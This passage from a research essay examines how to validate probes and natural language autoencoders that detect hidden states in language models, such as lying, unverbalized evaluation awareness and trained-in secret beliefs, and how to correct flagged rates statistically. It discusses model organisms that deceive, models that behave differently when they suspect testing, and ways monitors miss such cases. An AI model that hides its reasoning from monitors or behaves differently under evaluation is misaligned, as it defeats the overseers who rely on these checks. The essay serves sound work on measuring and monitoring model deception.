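The second condition from *Telling FIBS* comes closer to measuring the belief itself. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute used it to build a test of lie detectors. They asked models trivia questions under a neutral prompt, kept only the questions that a model answered correctly, and then used system prompts to make it lie about them. Because the model had already answered these questions correctly, ignorance alone can't explain its wrong answers.

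Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, apply the same idea to a different state, being misled by a hint. They showed Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the right option in the first 30 and a wrong one in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square and asked again. If the answer changed, they counted the model as influenced by the hint. This label doesn't depend on any theory of belief, since it is based on what the model does without the hint. But if answers vary from run to run, a single repeat will mislabel some cases.

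Even a well-labeled state may not be readable from the model's activations. The NLA's score on this test stopped improving early in training, and changes that helped on most other tests did not raise it. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done otherwise. When activations carry little information about a state, a detector's low sensitivity is due as much to the model as to the detector.

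Neutral elicitation assumes that the belief persists when the context changes, which the Qwen example puts in doubt. Evaluation awareness poses a further problem, because asking about a suspicion can create it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation, but objected that the model could then combine clues it had not put together while writing, and that a deceptive model might not answer honestly. A "yes" is decent evidence that the transcript looks like a test to the model now, but weaker evidence that it did when the probe took its reading.

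### Models trained to have the state

Researchers can also train a model to have a known state. Such a model is called a model organism, and the simplest ones hide a secret word. Bazzani and Mossing had a grader guess the word from NLA descriptions and checked whether it was among the top three guesses. The word is known exactly, so there is little dispute about the true state. It is harder to give a model a known belief, because training shapes what a model does and only indirectly what it believes. Smith and colleagues compare some trained deception to an opossum playing dead, which the animal can do without any idea of what the predator will think.

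Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of published model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One earlier model, trained to believe secretly that its user was a woman, still treated the user as a man 23% of the time. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 new organisms and kept only the responses in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief. Some organisms also had to use the belief in unfamiliar tasks, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The two base models used the trained gender in 60% and 78% of such cases. Even a model that holds the belief may score below 100%, because it can give an acceptable answer without using the belief.

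This is the most careful of these checks, but it is circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Proving that a model secretly holds a belief is already a form of lie detection, so the validation set contains only lies that some method can detect. It leaves out the undetected lies, which are the ones a probe is meant to find. In their tests, a grader that read the model's reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.82, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to choose the cases. Smith and colleagues add that when labels are taken from written reasoning, any deception the model does not write down is labelled honest. Training a model to hide its belief better makes the test harder but removes the behaviour that would confirm the belief.

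A model organism's behaviour can also serve as a label. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to use type hints, an optional notation in Python code, more often in test-like contexts than in deployment-like ones. They then suppressed every detected mention of testing in the models' reasoning. The difference in type hints remained, so the models must still have been distinguishing the contexts. Probes trained on contrasts outside coding separated the models' responses with an AUROC of 0.81 in one model and 0.71 in another. But in the first model the remaining difference in type hints was only 7.0%, which could arise if the model told the contexts apart in a small minority of responses. The behaviour therefore supports the label for the responses as a group, but not for each one.

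Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, reports that probes which catch a model that knows its behaviour is harmful almost entirely miss one trained to believe that the same behaviour is right. The experiments used small models and one artificial task, and the claim about the second model's beliefs rests largely on how it was trained. If we are counting knowing deception, the probes are correct not to flag the second model, because a sincere model doesn't have that state, but if we are counting harmful aims, every unflagged transcript is a miss. So even if we measured the prevalence of knowing deception perfectly and found it low, we would still know little about how many models are harmful.

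### Transcripts presumed free of the state

To estimate a probe's specificity without confirmed negatives, researchers usually use ordinary text in which the state ought to be absent. Cooney and colleagues presumed that a set of responses to everyday instructions was honest, and set their probes' thresholds to flag 1% of those responses. Such text is plentiful and is probably the best source of negatives for a rare state.

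The presumption can fail in two ways. First, some of the transcripts may have the state, which makes the probe's specificity look worse than it is. Suppose the state is present in 1% of them, and the probe has a sensitivity of 80% and an actual false positive rate of 0.5%. The probe then flags about 1.3% of the collection, and more than half of those apparent false positives are correct. Second, ordinary text may contain few of the near misses that confuse a detector, which makes specificity look better than it will be in use. The two flags among the Claude Code controls, both on conversations about designing evaluations, were near misses of this sort.

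Mistakes in handling the negatives can also distort a probe's measured sensitivity. An earlier deception probe had a reported sensitivity of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set its threshold, and correcting it lowered the sensitivity to 73.2%.

### What a grader agrees with

Many validation sets get their labels from graders, who may be people or other models. The grader in the NLA study agreed closely with the researchers, but they all read the same descriptions. For the grader's label to be right about the model, the description also has to be true of the activation, and the activation has to reflect the state.

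NLA training checks a description only by whether the second model can rebuild the activation from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that success on this test shows that the text identifies the activation, which a wrong description can also do, just as a street address identifies a house without describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result by Chalnev that is consistent with this. Descriptions from a closely related system picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

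Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested the link one claim at a time. He took descriptions from a published NLA for a Qwen model, changed one specific claim in each to a false alternative, and measured whether the rebuilt activation got worse. The original descriptions rebuilt the activations well, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But changing a claim made a detectable difference for only about 2% of the 1,517 specific claims tested. Paraphrasing did little harm, while masking the content words ruined the score, so the rebuilt activation seems to depend mostly on the description's general topic. The 2% is a lower bound, since the method missed most cases of a topic known to be in the activation.

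In artificial data where he knew every fact, Dingeto found that the two halves of the NLA developed private codes, in which false wording helped the second half rebuild the activation. When he replaced the second half with a separately trained model, reconstruction mostly stopped depending on these false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their own NLAs with paraphrase, translation and shuffled bullet points, and found little sign of private codes. Both findings can be right, since the systems are very different in size, but a good reconstruction score can't serve as a reference label for any single claim.

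Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often make false claims about the text. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by rewarding true ones late in training. These results cover only claims that someone can check against the text, such as "the user mentions a king", so they don't show how often a claim like "the model suspects a test" is false.

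To test whether the NLA's flags track the state itself, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared evaluations with ordinary use, pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with testing, and rewrote prompts from 11 evaluations to look more realistic. The flagged rate changed as expected in the first two tests and fell or stayed level with the more realistic prompts. This is good evidence that the NLA responds to something related to suspicion, but it does not establish the NLA's error rates. If those rates are the same in the two conditions being compared, which they may not be, the change in the flagged rate equals the change in prevalence multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

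A 20-point rise in the probe's positive rate could come from a 25-point rise in prevalence with a slope of 0.8, or from an 80-point rise with a slope of 0.25. The manipulation therefore shows that the slope is above zero, but not how large it is. Some statistical methods combine several detectors to estimate error rates without reference labels, but these methods require their own assumptions.

### Wrong labels and rare states

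Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of their labels are wrong, with a 95% interval from 0.57% to 0.99%. They had a strong model, Claude Fable 5, read a sample of the transcripts under detailed rules and counted its disagreements with the stored labels. This again measures agreement with a grader and does not directly measure belief. The transcripts had also passed a filter that kept only those on which several cheaper graders all matched the label, which removed most of the ambiguous ones. Labels on unfiltered transcripts are likely to be wrong more often.

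An error rate of 0.74% is harmless in their collection, where half the transcripts contain a falsehood. It isn't harmless if the state is rare. Suppose that we label 10,000 transcripts and get 0.74% of each kind wrong:

| True prevalence | Labelled as having the state | Of these, really have it | Share really having it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,963 | 99% |
| 10% | 1,059 | 993 | 94% |
| 1% | 173 | 99 | 58% |
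| 0.5% | 123 | 50 | 40% |
| 0.1% | 84 | 10 | 12% |

The last column is also the sensitivity that we would measure for a perfect detector. At a prevalence of 0.5%, it would flag all 50 real cases and none of the 73 mistakenly labelled as positive, so we would wrongly conclude that it misses 60% of cases. Correcting for this would inflate the flagged rate by a factor of about two and a half. Counting the labels directly would also overestimate the prevalence, giving 1.2% instead of 0.5%.

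Errors in the labels can also make a probe look more accurate than it is. If the grader and the probe both react to any mention of evaluations, they make the same mistakes, and each shared mistake counts as a success for the probe. More data won't reveal this problem unless it includes labels from a different source.

### Sensitivity depends on the mix of cases

A few wrong labels hardly matter in a validation set with as many positives as negatives. For a rare state, however, building such a set usually means inducing the state, and induced cases tend to be blatant, so the probe can look more sensitive than it is on natural cases. Medical tests have the same problem. A cancer test detects large tumours more reliably than small ones, so it looks more sensitive in hospital patients with advanced disease than it will when used to screen people who feel well. Epidemiologists call this a spectrum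 effect.

A probe's sensitivity is an average over the kinds of positives it is tested on. Suppose a probe catches 95% of strong suspicions and 30% of faint ones. If nine in ten positives in the validation set are strong, its sensitivity is 88.5%. If only two in ten are strong in the transcripts we want to count, its sensitivity there is 43%, even though it still catches the same share of each kind. Specificity varies in the same way with the share of near misses among the negatives. A measured sensitivity therefore applies only to a particular mix of cases, and the mix in real use is generally unknown.

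The results of Cooney and colleagues show how large the effect can be. They compared lies that a prompt had asked for with lies that training had instilled, using the same base models. A balanced accuracy of 0.5 is what guessing achieves. Doubling the figure and subtracting 1 gives the slope of the flagged rate:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Slope, prompted | Slope, trained |
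|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the statement itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

With a slope of 0.04, the flagged rate would rise by only four percentage points if the state went from never occurring to always occurring. Part of the collapse comes from the threshold, because the first probe's AUROC fell less steeply, from 0.91 to 0.75. To find the rest of the cause, Cooney and colleagues prompted untrained models to keep the same secret about the user's gender. The first and third detectors still did poorly, so the kind of lie was enough to impair them. The second did well (0.85), which suggests that the training caused its decline.

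### How many transcripts it takes

Even if the labels are right and the cases are representative, a probe that flags none of 300 negatives could still have a false positive rate close to 1%. If the rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in n independent negatives is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which is about 5% when p = 1% and n = 300. In general, when no events occur in n trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on the event rate is about 3/n (the rule of three). The same rule applies to misses, so a probe that catches all of 30 positives may have a sensitivity of only 90%.

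This limit is severe when the state is rare. Even if a probe produces no false positives on 300 negatives, a flagged rate of 1% in new transcripts is compatible with a state that never occurs. Lowering the upper limit on the false positive rate to 0.1% would require about 3,000 negatives with no false positives.

Those have to be 3,000 separate transcripts, because errors on tokens or turns from the same transcript tend to cluster. If each transcript supplies m readings, and any two readings from the same transcript have a correlation of r, then n readings carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. For example, 300 turns from 30 transcripts, ten from each, with a correlation of 0.5, are equivalent to about 55 independent turns, so the upper limit on the false alarm rate after zero false alarms is 5.5% instead of 1%. If the turns in a transcript always agree, the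 300 turns are equivalent to 30, and the limit is about 10%.

Villuri and colleagues deal with this by resampling. Their 1,200 logic problems come from only 30 logical structures, so they draw whole structures at random, with replacement, and recompute the result 2,000 times to see how much it varies. This method fails if a probe makes no errors, because every resample also has no errors and the interval has zero width. In that case, it is safer to apply the rule of three to the number of groups. The right group is sometimes larger than a transcript. Cooney and colleagues' test of prompted lying has about 5,000 samples, but they come from 128 system prompts, 64 for honesty and 64 for lying. If a probe's errors depend mainly on the system prompt, the effective sample size for its false positive rate is closer to 64 than to 2,500.

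## Correcting the flagged rate and stating its uncertainty

Once we have a sensitivity and a specificity, however rough, we can run the equation for the flagged rate backwards. The equation was:

flagged rate = false positive rate + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × prevalence

If we subtract the false positive rate from both sides, divide by the slope, and write the false positive rate as 1 − specificity, we get:

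prevalence = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Machine-learning researchers call it "adjusted count", the name used in *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian leanings in language models. The flagged rate would equal the false positive rate if no transcript had the state, and the sensitivity if every transcript had it. The estimate is how far the observed flagged rate is from the false positive rate, as a fraction of the distance between the false positive rate and the sensitivity.

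Suppose a probe flags 500 of 10,000 transcripts, or 5%. In its validation set, it detected 80 of 100 known positives and wrongly flagged 10 of 500 known negatives, so its sensitivity is 80% and its false positive rate is 2%. Subtracting the false positive rate from the flagged rate, then dividing by the difference between the sensitivity and the false positive rate, gives an estimated true rate of (5 − 2)/(80 − 2), or 3.85%. As a check, if 385 of the 10,000 transcripts have the state, the probe would flag 308 of them and about 192 of the other 9,615, for a total of 500.

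### Error rates have to carry over

The formula uses the probe's error rates in the transcripts we are counting, but we measured those rates in the validation set, so they must be the same in both. Edwards and colleagues call this requirement transportability, and they think a lack of suitable information about sensitivity and specificity may be the largest barrier to using the estimator.

The estimator is sensitive to small violations of this assumption. If the probe's false positive rate is 3% in the new transcripts instead of 2%, the same 500 flags give an estimated prevalence of 2.6%. If the rate is 5%, the estimate is zero. Lower sensitivity can shift the estimate about as far in the other direction. The probe described earlier, which detected strong suspicions well but faint ones poorly, had a sensitivity of 43% where most suspicions were faint. With that sensitivity and a 2% false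 positive rate, the estimated prevalence is 7.3%.

The validation set and the target set can have different prevalences. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan–Gladen estimator to language models that grade other models' answers. They assume only that the grader's error rates on correct and incorrect answers are each the same in both sets. In one simulation, half of the target answers were correct, while the share of correct answers in the validation set varied from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased throughout, but a correction that assumes the same share of the grader's positive verdicts is right in both sets did not. A validation set for a rare state can therefore be half positives even if the target has one positive in a hundred.

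But Lee and colleagues' guarantee covers only changes in how many cases there are, not changes in what the cases are like. More validation data doesn't solve this problem. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used the same correction to compare a model's behaviour under two prompts, and the interval for the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points. The paper notes that a larger validation sample would have narrowed the interval, but the estimate would still have depended on the assumption that error rates from 288 audited rows applied to the 300 items of interest.

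The correction also assumes that the reference labels are right, which is never certain for hidden states, and the interval formulas below assume that transcripts are independent of one another.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Even if the error rates carry over perfectly, we have only estimated them, from 100 positives and 500 negatives. The usual way to include this is the delta method. We take the sampling variance of each measured rate and multiply it by the square of how far the estimate moves when that rate moves slightly. Then we add up the results. Rogan and Gladen gave the formula in 1978:

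variance = [F(1 − F)/n + P² × Se(1 − Se)/m<sub>1</sub> + (1 − P)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m<sub>0</sub>] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here F is the flagged rate among n transcripts, P is the estimated prevalence, Se is the sensitivity measured on m<sub>1</sub> positives, and Sp is the specificity measured on m<sub>0</sub> negatives. In the worked example, the three terms contribute as follows:

| Measured rate | Its standard error | Shift in the estimate per point | Resulting standard error | Share of variance |
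|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate (500 of 10,000) | 0.22 points | 1.28 points | 0.28 points | 11% |
| Sensitivity (80 of 100) | 4.0 points | 0.05 points | 0.20 points | 5% |
| False positive rate (10 of 500) | 0.63 points | 1.23 points | 0.77 points | 84% |

The variances add, so the total standard error is 0.84 points, and the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from 2.2% to 5.5%. Reporting the flagged rate with only its ordinary sampling error would give 5% ± 0.4 points, an interval about a quarter as wide that doesn't contain the corrected estimate.

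The sensitivity is by far the least certain of the three rates, but its uncertainty has little effect on this estimate. Because the state is rare, an error in the sensitivity changes the estimate only in proportion to the small number of true positives, whereas an error in the false positive rate applies to the 96% of transcripts without the state.

Running the probe on 100,000 transcripts instead of 10,000 would barely narrow the interval, to 2.3–5.4%, whereas labelling 2,000 more negatives would narrow it to 2.9–4.8% if the probe again flagged 2% of them. Lee and colleagues give an approximate rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between positives and negatives. In this example, the rule gives about six negatives for every positive. Splitting the same 600 labels evenly would widen the interval to 1.8–5.9%.

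Their procedure finds the ratio from a small pilot, for instance ten examples of each kind. That is probably too few for a good probe, because with a false positive rate of 2%, ten negatives produce no false positives 82% of the time.

In an example from Edwards and colleagues, a small validation sample makes the corrected estimate very uncertain. Of 225 pregnant women in an East African survey, 12 (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected women. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance comes from estimating the false positive rate on only 32 women. The corrected prevalence would have been 5.7% with no false positives among them and −1.0% with two.

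### Estimates below zero and other failures

The formula gives a negative prevalence, which is impossible, whenever the flagged rate is below the measured false positive rate. If our probe had flagged 150 of the 10,000 transcripts, or 1.5%, the estimate would be −0.6%, with an interval from −2.3% to 1.0%. Ten false alarms in 500 are quite compatible with a true false positive rate of 1.5% or less, so chance variation in the validation set is enough to explain the negative estimate. Such a result suggests that the state is rare or absent.

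Researchers usually truncate such estimates, replacing anything below zero with zero. This is harmless in a single report that keeps the upper limit, but it biases the average of many estimates upward. Suppose that many teams, each with its own validation set of this size, apply such a probe to transcripts that never have the state. Their raw estimates scatter around zero, but truncation sets the negative ones to zero, which raises the average to about 0.3%.

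A negative estimate that sampling error can't explain shows that the error rates don't apply to these transcripts, and truncating it to zero would hide the problem. The same holds for an estimate above 100%, which appears when the flagged rate exceeds the sensitivity. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) mentions an Australian study of the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* that reported only the share of positive tests. Correcting for the test's errors would have produced a negative prevalence in two age groups. Flor and colleagues suggest that in such cases it may be better not to adjust until someone has found out what is wrong with the error rates.

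The correction is also unreliable when the slope in its denominator, sensitivity minus the false positive rate, is close to zero. At exactly zero, the detector flags cases with and without the state equally often, and the formula is undefined. Just above zero, the formula still gives an answer, but every error gets larger. With a slope of 0.78, a one-point error in the flagged rate becomes a 1.3-point error in the prevalence. With a slope of 0.04, as the statement probe had on trained lies in Cooney and colleagues' tests, it becomes a 25-point error, and no correction can make such a probe useful for counting.

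*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an automatic quality check on an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The check flagged none of 100 rounds of conversation in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. It was triggered only by crashes and a few fixed rules, and did not use the quality scores that another part of the system produced. When the flagged rate is zero, the numerator is specificity − 1, which is zero or negative, so the estimate cannot be positive no matter how many defects there are.

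They conclude that a detector that raises no flags can't put any limit on the true rate without independent human data. They are right about this check, since it caught none of the 23 defects and its sensitivity may well be zero. But a lack of flags is informative to the extent that we already know the detector would have flagged real cases. If separate evidence had shown a sensitivity of 80%, no flags in 100 rounds would mean a flagged rate probably below 3% and a prevalence below about 4%.

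### Choosing an interval

The delta method assumes the estimate's errors follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when counts are small or rates are close to 0 or 1. It is least reliable for probes with the fewest validation errors. Suppose our probe had flagged none of the 500 negatives and 100 of the 10,000 transcripts. The variance term for specificity would then be zero, so the calculation would treat specificity as known to be exactly 100%. It would give a prevalence of 1.25%, with an interval from 1.0% to 1.5%. But by the rule of three, the false positive rate could be as high as 0.6%, enough to produce about 60 of the 100 flags.

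In 2014 Lang and Reiczigel published an interval that avoids this. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts used to estimate sensitivity, does the same for specificity, and adds about two of each to the flag counts. Then it applies the delta formula to the adjusted rates and shifts the centre slightly. In the case without false alarms, the interval becomes 0.5–1.6%. In the original worked example, the counts were large enough that the interval, 1.9–5.4%, is close to the delta method's 2.2–5.5%.

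Flor and colleagues compared these methods on simulated data. They drew 1,000 combinations of prevalence, error rates and sample sizes, simulated each combination 1,000 times, and checked how often each method's 95% interval contained the true prevalence. The delta-method interval contained it clearly less than 95% of the time, as did the intervals from three methods that treat the error rates as exactly known. The Lang–Reiczigel interval and a Bayesian interval both came close to 95%, but they had to be longer than the others to do so. In 4% of the simulations, the Rogan–Gladen estimate was below 0% or above 100%.

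This is good evidence against using the delta method by default, but the simulated prevalences were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so few of them were as low as 1%. Lee and colleagues' simulations of the Lang–Reiczigel interval included a true rate of zero, and coverage stayed close to 95% there too, though the grader's false positive rate was 30%. Neither study simulated a very specific detector for a very rare state, which is the situation in which most probes will have to work.

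None of these formulas accounts for grouped transcripts. Suppose the 500 negatives were ten transcripts from each of 50 system prompts, and the probe's errors on transcripts that share a prompt had a correlation of 0.5. The negatives would then carry as much information as 91 independent ones, and the delta-method interval in the worked example would widen from 2.2–5.5% to 0.2–7.5%.

A cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups as Villuri and colleagues did, handles this without needing to know the correlation. The interval is the middle 95% of the prevalences recomputed from the resamples. The bootstrap must redraw the validation set as well as the target transcripts. *AuAu* redraws its annotated examples along with its tasks. In our worked example, redrawing only the target transcripts would leave out nearly nine tenths of the variance. If the validation set contains no errors, the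 bootstrap fails just as the delta method does.

A Bayesian model starts with a probability distribution (a prior) for each unknown rate, then finds the combinations of prevalence, sensitivity and specificity that could plausibly have produced all the counts. Because the prior for prevalence covers only 0 to 100%, the estimate can't fall outside that range. In Flor and colleagues' simulations, the Bayesian estimates were slightly more accurate than the Rogan–Gladen estimates, and the Bayesian intervals were slightly shorter than Lang and Reiczigel's.

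Because of the constraint, a Bayesian average is above zero even if the state never occurs. If the probe is useless, the estimate depends only on the prior. A uniform prior, which is a common choice, treats every prevalence from 0 to 100% as equally likely, so a useless probe yields an average estimate of 50%. The upper and lower limits therefore deserve more attention than the average.

For a single probe with independent transcripts, the Lang–Reiczigel interval is probably the best choice because it needs only a few lines of arithmetic. The Bayesian approach is worth the effort when the error rates vary from one setting to another, as they did in a much-disputed survey early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

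### Fifty positive tests in Santa Clara

On 3 and 4 April 2020, researchers from Stanford and elsewhere tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the coronavirus. Fifty tests, or 1.5%, were positive. The first version of *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues, 2020) estimated the true prevalence at between 2.5% and 4.2%. That range implied 48,000 to 81,000 infections, 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases, and a death rate of 0.12–0.2% among the infected, far lower than most estimates at the time.

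The test had wrongly flagged two of 401 blood samples taken before the pandemic, a false positive rate of 0.5%. At that rate, about 17 of the 50 positives would be false. But the 95% interval that Bendavid and colleagues gave for the specificity, 98.3–99.9%, allowed a false positive rate of up to 1.7%, and a rate of 1.5% would account for all 50. If the true rate were 1.5%, the test would still flag two or fewer of 401 clean samples about 6% of the time, so this evidence couldn't quite rule out that nobody in the survey had been infected.

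Correcting for false positives should lower the estimate, but it ended up above 1.5% because Bendavid and colleagues first weighted their sample to match the county by sex, ethnicity and postcode, which raised the positive share to 2.8%. They then corrected for the test's errors. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) points out that the weighting in effect turned 50 positives into 94, and that weighting before correcting can understate the uncertainty. The paper's Bayesian model, starting from the same 94 positives, gave 1.9%, with an interval from 0.09% to 3.5%.

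The sample was also clustered, because participants could bring a child from their household and relatives tend to infect one another. Accounting for this widened the interval for the weighted share from 2.2–3.4% to 1.5–4.2%. The final interval in the scenario that combined all the validation data was 2.0–3.5%, which is narrower than the clustered interval even though it was supposed to also include uncertainty about the test.

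Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the unweighted counts. Their first model uses three sets of counts: 50 positives among 3,330 residents, 399 negatives among 401 clean samples, and 103 positives among 122 samples from people known to have been infected. With uniform priors on all three rates, the 95% interval for the prevalence is 0 to 1.8%. A newer version of the code, by Gelman and Vehtari (2022) in *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing*, gives a lower end of 0.09%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate from the same counts is 1.2%, and about 72% of its variance comes from the specificity.

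Bendavid and colleagues then revised their report using much more validation data, 3,324 clean samples from 13 studies. The test had wrongly flagged 16 of them, again about 0.5%. The larger sample seemed to reduce the uncertainty, and the new interval for the unweighted prevalence was 0.7–1.8%.

But the false positive rate varied between studies. In the largest, the test flagged none of 1,102 samples. In the four with the highest rates, it flagged 11 of 341, or 3.2%. Those four had a tenth of the samples and more than two thirds of the false positives. The other nine had a combined rate of 0.17%. Pooling all 13 gives a precise average, but the Santa Clara survey had its own false positive rate, and we don't know how close it was to that average. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020), which uses a different method, agrees with the narrower intervals only if Santa Clara's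 false positive rate was close to the 0.5% average.

Gelman and Carpenter's second model accounts for this variation. It is hierarchical, meaning that each study has its own specificity and sensitivity, drawn from a common distribution whose width the model also estimates. This works tolerably well for specificity, which was measured in 13 studies. Sensitivity was measured in only three, in which the test detected 92%, 73% and 71% of infections, and three studies are too few to rule out that sensitivity varies widely. Under a weak prior on the width, the interval for the prevalence ran from 0 to 16%. The upper end corresponds to a test that misses most infections. Gelman and Carpenter considered this unrealistic and chose a tighter prior, under which a typical sensitivity in a new study would lie between about 78% and 87%. The interval then ran from 0.1% to 2.1%.

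The answer depends on the prior, which is a fair complaint. Gelman and Carpenter reply that every analysis of these data depends on such a choice, and that pooling the studies amounts to assuming that error rates don't vary between them. The second point is stronger because the counts contradict that assumption. The data are consistent with both a prevalence near zero and Bendavid and colleagues' original claims. Gelman and Carpenter conclude that the survey alone isn't enough to choose between them, not that nobody in the county was infected.

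Other measurements from the region point to the low end. *SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence and neutralizing activity in donor and patient blood* found antibodies in 0.26% of 387 hospital patients without respiratory complaints and 0.1% of 1,000 blood donors in the San Francisco Bay Area in early April 2020. Neither group represents Santa Clara County, so this is suggestive at most. Bendavid and colleagues stood by higher estimates in the journal version, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), which reports 1.2% without weighting (0.7–1.8%) and 2.8% with it (1.3–4.2%).

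A probe is in a worse position than the antibody test because it usually has only one validation set. One set of negatives can't show how much the false positive rate varies between settings, so that variation has to be estimated from experience with other probes, which suggests it can be large. Under Gelman and Carpenter's tighter prior, rates differ between studies by about 0.3 on the log-odds scale, which would turn a false positive rate of 1% into something between 0.7% and 1.3%. The worst model update in Shire and Kim's tests shifted such a rate by 2.9 on the same scale, to about 15%.

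### What the 26% could mean

Anthropic reports signs of evaluation awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. This figure comes from the any-of-50 rule. The only direct evidence of the rule's false positive rate is the control, in which it flagged two of 50 Claude Code transcripts. Nobody has measured its sensitivity.

If we take the control at face value, the false positive rate is 4%. The exact 95% interval for two in 50 runs from 0.5% to 13.7%. Here is the corrected prevalence for those three values and a range of assumed sensitivities:

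| Assumed sensitivity | False positive rate 0.5% | False positive rate 4% | False positive rate 13.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26% | 23% | 14% |
| 80% | 32% | 29% | 19% |
| 50% | 52% | 48% | 34% |
| 30% | 86% | 85% | 75% |

If the NLA detects every aware transcript and has a false positive rate of 4%, the flagged rate of 26% corrects to 23%. If it detects only half of them, with the same false positive rate, the estimate is 48%. If the control produced unusually few false positives by chance and the true rate is 13.7%, the estimate with perfect sensitivity is 14%. Sensitivity can't be below 26% if the false positive rate is also below 26%, because there would have to be more aware transcripts than transcripts in total.

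These figures are a range under stated assumptions, not a confidence interval, because we have no data on how probable each row is. The limited evidence available is against the top row, since the NLA's undercount on the blackmail test means that its sensitivity there was below 100%. If the same is true on SWE-bench, the correction for misses could easily outweigh the correction for false alarms, and 26% would be too low.

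The false positive rates in the columns are no more certain. Anthropic also reports signs of awareness in less than 1% of ordinary claude.ai conversations. With a false positive rate of 4%, the formula turns that into a prevalence of −3% or lower, which is impossible. Either the two flags among 50 controls were due to chance and the true false positive rate is below 1%, in which case the left-hand column is closest to the truth, or the NLA's false positive rate differs between coding sessions and ordinary chat. If it differs, we can't assume that a rate measured on Claude Code sessions applies to SWE-bench problems either, since those may contain more of the material that triggers false positives.

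Settling this would require negatives from SWE-bench itself, meaning transcripts of benchmark problems on which the model certainly did not suspect a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have no way to identify such transcripts.

The assumed false positive rate matters more when the flagged rate is low. Anthropic reported a flagged rate of 16% for the test of destructive actions. With perfect sensitivity, the corrected rate is 12.5% if the false positive rate is 4%, but only 2.7% if it is 13.7%. A flagged rate of 5% would fall to 1% with the lower false positive rate and below zero with the higher one.

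This also assumes that naming the benchmark counts as awareness. Under a stricter definition, the model must suspect that someone is testing its conduct, and every transcript flagged only because a description mentioned SWE-bench becomes a false positive. We can't estimate how many of these there are from the two controls, because Claude Code users rarely ask for help with a benchmark problem. The false positive rate could then be far above 13.7%, and the prevalence far below 14%.

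## Choosing a threshold, or doing without one

We have treated a detector's threshold as fixed, but the flagged rate depends on which threshold we choose. As long as we know the error rates at that threshold, the corrected estimate stays the same on average, though its precision varies with the choice.

### Why a rare state calls for a strict threshold

Suppose a hidden state occurs in 2% of 10,000 transcripts. With a loose threshold, a probe catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. With a strict threshold, it catches 50% and wrongly flags 0.5%. Suppose also that we measured these rates on 100 known positives and 1,000 known negatives.

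| Threshold | Flagged rate | Corrected estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 6.70% | (6.70 − 5)/(90 − 5) = 2% | 0.85 points |
| Strict | 1.49% | (1.49 − 0.5)/(50 − 0.5) = 2% | 0.54 points |

The strict threshold gives the better estimate, even though it misses half the cases, because it leaves fewer false flags to subtract. The loose threshold produces about 490 false flags, and our estimate of that number is typically off by 68, more than a third of the 180 correct flags. The strict threshold produces about 49 false flags, and our estimate is typically off by 22, less than a quarter of the 100 correct flags.

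This advantage disappears as the state becomes more common. With the same validation set, the two thresholds give equally precise estimates at a prevalence of about 6.5%. At 30%, the standard error is 1.3 points for the loose threshold and 3.1 for the strict one, because the poorly measured sensitivity now matters most.

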